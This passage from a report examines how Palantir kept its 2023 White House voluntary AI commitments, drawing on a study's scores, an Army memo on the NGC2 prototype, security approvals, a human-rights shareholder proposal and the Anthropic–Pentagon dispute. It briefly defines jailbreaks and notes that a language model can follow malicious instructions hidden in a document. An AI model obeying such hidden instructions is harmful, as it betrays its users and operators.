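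This answer works better for some commitments than for others. Palantir may be unable to publish the results of a test on a military system, but it could still state that it red-teams AIP and describe the kinds of attack it tries, as other companies do for their products. Secrecy doesn't excuse the missing bounty, because outsiders can only respond to a bounty they know about. For this reason, the researchers found the low scores on bounties especially surprising.

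The researchers also agree that some of the promises, such as the one on model weights, suit some companies badly. But apart from the default marks, they held all 16 companies to the same tests. This seems to have favoured large developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies.

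The July signers, most of which belong to the forum, averaged 69.0%. They had two more months to publish documents, but Wang and colleagues think a more likely reason for their scores is that the commitments suited their businesses better. Palantir's low score therefore partly reflects its place in the industry, but a company that only runs other developers' models can still publish its product's limitations or reward people who find flaws.

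The study also can't separate the effects of the commitments from what companies would have done anyway. Palantir had commercial reasons to describe AIP's features and write terms of service, so it probably would have earned those points without signing the commitments.

### What the researchers recommend

The paper makes three recommendations for future commitments. Governments should write promises that specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They should tailor promises to each company or to its role in the supply chain. They should also require public progress reports, for example six months after signing, which could explain what a company changed because of the commitments.

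The researchers cite the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse as a model for tailoring, since these gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match their platforms. They also praise Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments, which links each promise to what the company has done. But they warn against taking companies' own accounts at face value. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty towards the commitments, but the researchers gave it no point because the company had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

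Tailored commitments would help most with a company like Palantir. A commitment written for companies that connect models to customers' systems could require them to test those connections and report the failures they find. But the simplest improvement would be a progress report, which Palantir could write without waiting for new commitments. The report would help settle whether AIP's zeros reflect missing work or missing documents.

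### Earlier reviews

Reviews published before the Wang study contain little about Palantir. For the first anniversary in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that signed in July 2023 what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. She did not ask Palantir, which signed in September 2023. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, her article found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but less on information sharing, bounties and public reporting.

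Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same month, discusses OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon but does not mention Palantir either. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told the outlet that most of them were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

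Transformer reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties and wrote that it had extended the programme to cover model issues. Either the programme changed or Transformer and the researchers interpreted its rules differently. More generally, the study's yes-or-no marks, including Palantir's seven points, show whether a company has a programme but not whether it is any good.

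In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed a separate pledge, the February 2024 Munich Security Conference accord on deceptive election content. Palantir does not appear to be among the accord's 27 signatories. The Brennan Center also asked some companies about the White House commitments. Replying for Amazon, Schrantz (2025) described red-teaming of the company's Nova models and watermarks on the images and video they generate.

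The Brennan Center assumed that the companies' replies were truthful and did not check them against outside information (*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). Wang and colleagues were stricter, since they required public documents and rejected some companies' claims. But they also relied on what companies wrote about themselves, and none of the reviewers tested AIP.

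## What government, press and investor records show

Government, press and investor records are a useful check on Palantir because the company doesn't control what goes into them. But they seldom mention the commitments, and most concern how soldiers and immigration officers use Palantir's software, a subject the commitments barely address.

### Whether the promises still stand

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments and published the answers in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied in general terms, and IBM also argued against mandatory outside audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

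The article has no response from the other seven companies, including Palantir. This is weak evidence that Palantir changed its mind, since Google, Meta and Apple are also among the seven. Jain's statement on the day of the signing therefore still appears to be Palantir's only public comment on the commitments.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The order instructed federal agencies, and the companies' commitments were in a separate document, so revoking the order did not cancel them. Neither the White House nor Palantir appears to have formally withdrawn the commitments since.

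Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in many of the same areas anyway. If both are right, any good behaviour by Palantir after 2024 is poor evidence that the commitments had an effect.

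### Has any law replaced them?

The commitments last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. Congress has passed no such law. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law.

It is doubtful that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers "substantially the same issues" as the voluntary commitments. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train foundation models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, which includes how they protect unreleased weights. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. These requirements overlap with the promises on testing, weights, public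 reporting and, in part, information sharing, but SB 53 does not require bug bounties, watermarks or research on societal risks.

Palantir easily exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold but is not known to have trained a model anywhere near its computing threshold. The law counts fine-tuning as well as training, so Palantir could conceivably become subject to it by fine-tuning a very large model. For now, the law regulates the companies whose models Palantir runs.

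Palantir's promises are probably still in effect. If SB 53 had ended the commitments, Palantir would have been released by a law that does not apply to it, which the drafters probably did not want. In the introduction to the July text, the White House said it would pursue "bipartisan legislation", which suggests that the drafters had federal law in mind.

### Later pledges

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish how they would assess severe risks from their most advanced models and when they would stop developing one. Of the eight companies that signed the White House commitments in September 2023, only Cohere and IBM were in this original group. The pledge made little sense for Palantir, which did not sign and mostly runs other firms' models.

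Palantir signed the EU's AI Pact in September 2024, along with more than 100 other companies. The pact's core pledges are to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems that the EU's AI Act is likely to treat as high-risk, and teach staff about AI. These pledges suit Palantir better than the White House text does, because they apply to companies that supply or use AI systems as well as those that train models. But they are less demanding, since none requires red-teaming or a bounty, and much of the work is preparation for the AI Act, which Palantir must obey in Europe anyway.

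### The Army memo

The most detailed outside criticism of a system containing Palantir's software is an internal US Army memo of 5 September 2025. The memo is an assessment of an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms.

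Stone (2025) described the memo for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Any authorised user of the system could open all its applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed review. Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army had to treat it as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could get in and stay undetected.

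Chiulli also blamed how the Army was running the project. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes the memo's complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Palantir replied, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said the companies had already dealt with the concerns. Four weeks after the memo, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone that many of the problems took only days or weeks to fix, but he thought one application still had vulnerabilities.

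Palantir's reply may well be accurate, but it answers only part of the criticism. The code flaws reported in the press were in other companies' applications, but the access control and logging failures affected the whole system. Palantir says elsewhere that its platforms log every interaction. That is compatible with the memo, because a log in Palantir's software would not necessarily record what a soldier did in another company's application. Part of the risk comes from how the components connect, as with Astra in AIP.

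The memo is relevant to the promises on red-teaming and security, but the September text probably covers none of the conduct the memo describes. The system was a military prototype, not a public release. The memo was about classified data and application code, not model weights, and Stone's account does not mention a foundation model. A bug bounty would not have helped much either, since outside researchers cannot normally examine a military network. The memo therefore doesn't show that Palantir broke a promise, though it does show the value of having someone other than the suppliers examine the whole system. Palantir never clearly promised to arrange such an examination for AIP.

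The Army kept both companies. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that Anduril would continue working with Palantir on the system's data layer, which combines Anduril's Lattice software with Palantir's Foundry. The work is part of a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion.

By August, the Army had described a much stricter process. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials said that every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it. They also said that during a recent test, monitoring software had detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it. These are the Army's own claims, made to reporters it had invited to an exercise, and the article does not mention Palantir.

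The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed NGC2 the same month. Its recommendations in *Army Modernization* (2026) were about schedules and costs. The GAO also cites an Army evaluation of a test in early 2026, which left the system's vulnerabilities to be reviewed at future events. Public records thus support Garciga's account of rapid fixes but do not confirm that the Army has solved every problem in the memo.

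### Security approvals

Palantir has also passed outside security reviews. FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* lists the company's government cloud as certified at the "High" level, with a date of 19 November 2024. In February 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, extended its approval to versions that run on customers' own hardware, including some that handle classified data. Palantir said AIP was among the products it could now install this way.

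These approvals are better evidence of AIP's security than anything in Palantir's marketing, because an outside body had to grant them. They are relevant to the promise to protect model weights, since a model stored in an approved environment gets the same controls as other sensitive data. But they mainly cover infrastructure, such as who can log in and how the system stores data. A cloud service could pass and still run a language model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. Palantir also needs such approvals to sell to these agencies, so it would have sought them even without the commitments.

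### The call for a human rights assessment

On 4 February 2026, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine asked Palantir's independent directors to commission an outside assessment of the human rights risks in the company's work for the Department of Homeland Security, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Levine oversees the investments of the city's five public pension systems. New York's city and state funds together held about $900 million of Palantir stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026).

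In the *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), Levine pointed out that Palantir had said in 2020 that it "purposefully" did not work for the branch of ICE that carries out deportations, because of the risk of disproportionate enforcement. Recent media reports suggested that it now did. Levine wanted the board to publish the assessment's non-proprietary findings, and cited Airbnb and Uber as companies that had commissioned similar reviews.

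Palantir does not appear to have answered Levine publicly. A month later, Palantir (2026) defended its work for ICE in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Under a pilot contract, ICE uses a tool called ELITE to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders. Palantir said its role was to combine data that ICE was already entitled to use, including records showing that a court had blocked someone's removal. It denied building a master database across federal departments. It also said it would keep to its human rights policy "even if we are unable to publicly report on the specifics".

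The Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, submitted a shareholder proposal in December 2025 asking Palantir to publish a human rights assessment of all its products. The board opposed the proposal in Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), saying that confidentiality terms and classification laws would prevent the company from assessing some of its work, including its work for ICE. It added that customers own their data, so there are legal and ethical limits on how far Palantir can monitor or control what they do with its software. The board also said Palantir had refused work for government agencies in China, which is more specific than the general claim in its annual report.

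The board has a point about classified work, which an outside assessor might never be allowed to see. But the proposal let Palantir leave out proprietary information, and a useful assessment could focus on how the company designs its safeguards and decides which contracts to accept, much of which could be assessed without a customer's files.

Shareholders rejected the proposal on 3 June 2026. *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, a page run by PRI, a network of responsible investors, reports that 12.47% of votes were in favour. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which campaigned for the proposal, reports 13% and calculates that 56% of shareholders outside the company supported it.

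The campaigners' figure of 56% support among outside shareholders is probably much too high. Palantir's three founders have special shares that bring their combined vote to just under half of the votes present on a proposal like this. If they cast all of those votes against it, the 13% of total votes in favor would be about 26% of the remaining votes. The campaigners say they subtracted the insiders' shares listed in the proxy statement. Its ownership table includes more than 59 million shares, each worth ten votes, that insiders had a right to acquire but did not yet own. Subtracting those as well would understate the number of outside votes and so overstate the percentage in favor.

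The proposal still received considerable support, about a quarter of outside votes. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the supporters included Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. The Sisters filed the proposal again in October.

This dispute relates to the promises on public reporting and research into societal risks. Neither promise requires a human rights assessment, and the detailed reporting duty applies only to public releases of models. Levine's letter does not mention AI or the commitments, and Palantir describes ELITE as a way to combine data but does not say whether it uses a language model. The dispute cannot show whether ICE misused the tool or what Palantir's own reviews concluded. The September text allows for "contractual obligations", and the board's response shows how much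 of Palantir's government work such an exception could keep from the public.

### Who limits what the Pentagon does with AI models

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department disputed whether Anthropic could write limits on the use of its Claude models into its contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department later designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Palantir was involved because the Pentagon mainly used Claude through Palantir's software. Karp told Fortune in March, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*).

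Karp wanted different rules for using AI at home and abroad. He was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use it, and suggested that technology companies form a consortium to set those limits. For the military he supported "wide license", arguing that China, Russia and Iran would build the same tools whatever the United States did. He said that the department had no plans to use these products domestically.

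The commitments do not settle this argument, because they forbid no particular use and because the sentence on roles does not specify whether a developer's limits should bind a customer that uses the model through another company. Palantir could use the permissions in its software to restrict what a model can do, or refuse a contract, but Karp thinks it should leave most military decisions to the Pentagon.

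The arrangement also affects what a developer can learn about its own model. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, alleged that Palantir had told the department Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir outside routine technical matters. Whoever is right, a developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model must rely on Palantir or the customer to report failures. The promise to share information about risks could cover such reports, but it does not specify what a company like Palantir owes the developers whose models it runs.

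An interview is limited evidence of how this works in practice, because it does not show the terms of Palantir's contracts, the restrictions built into its military software, or who holds Claude's weights on those systems.

Karp's proposed consortium would go further than the White House commitments, because it would restrict what agencies could do with AI. Its rules would also be hard to enforce. Six weeks after the interview, Palantir's board told shareholders that the company had only a limited ability to monitor how customers used its software, and a domestic agency that broke the rules would be one of those customers.
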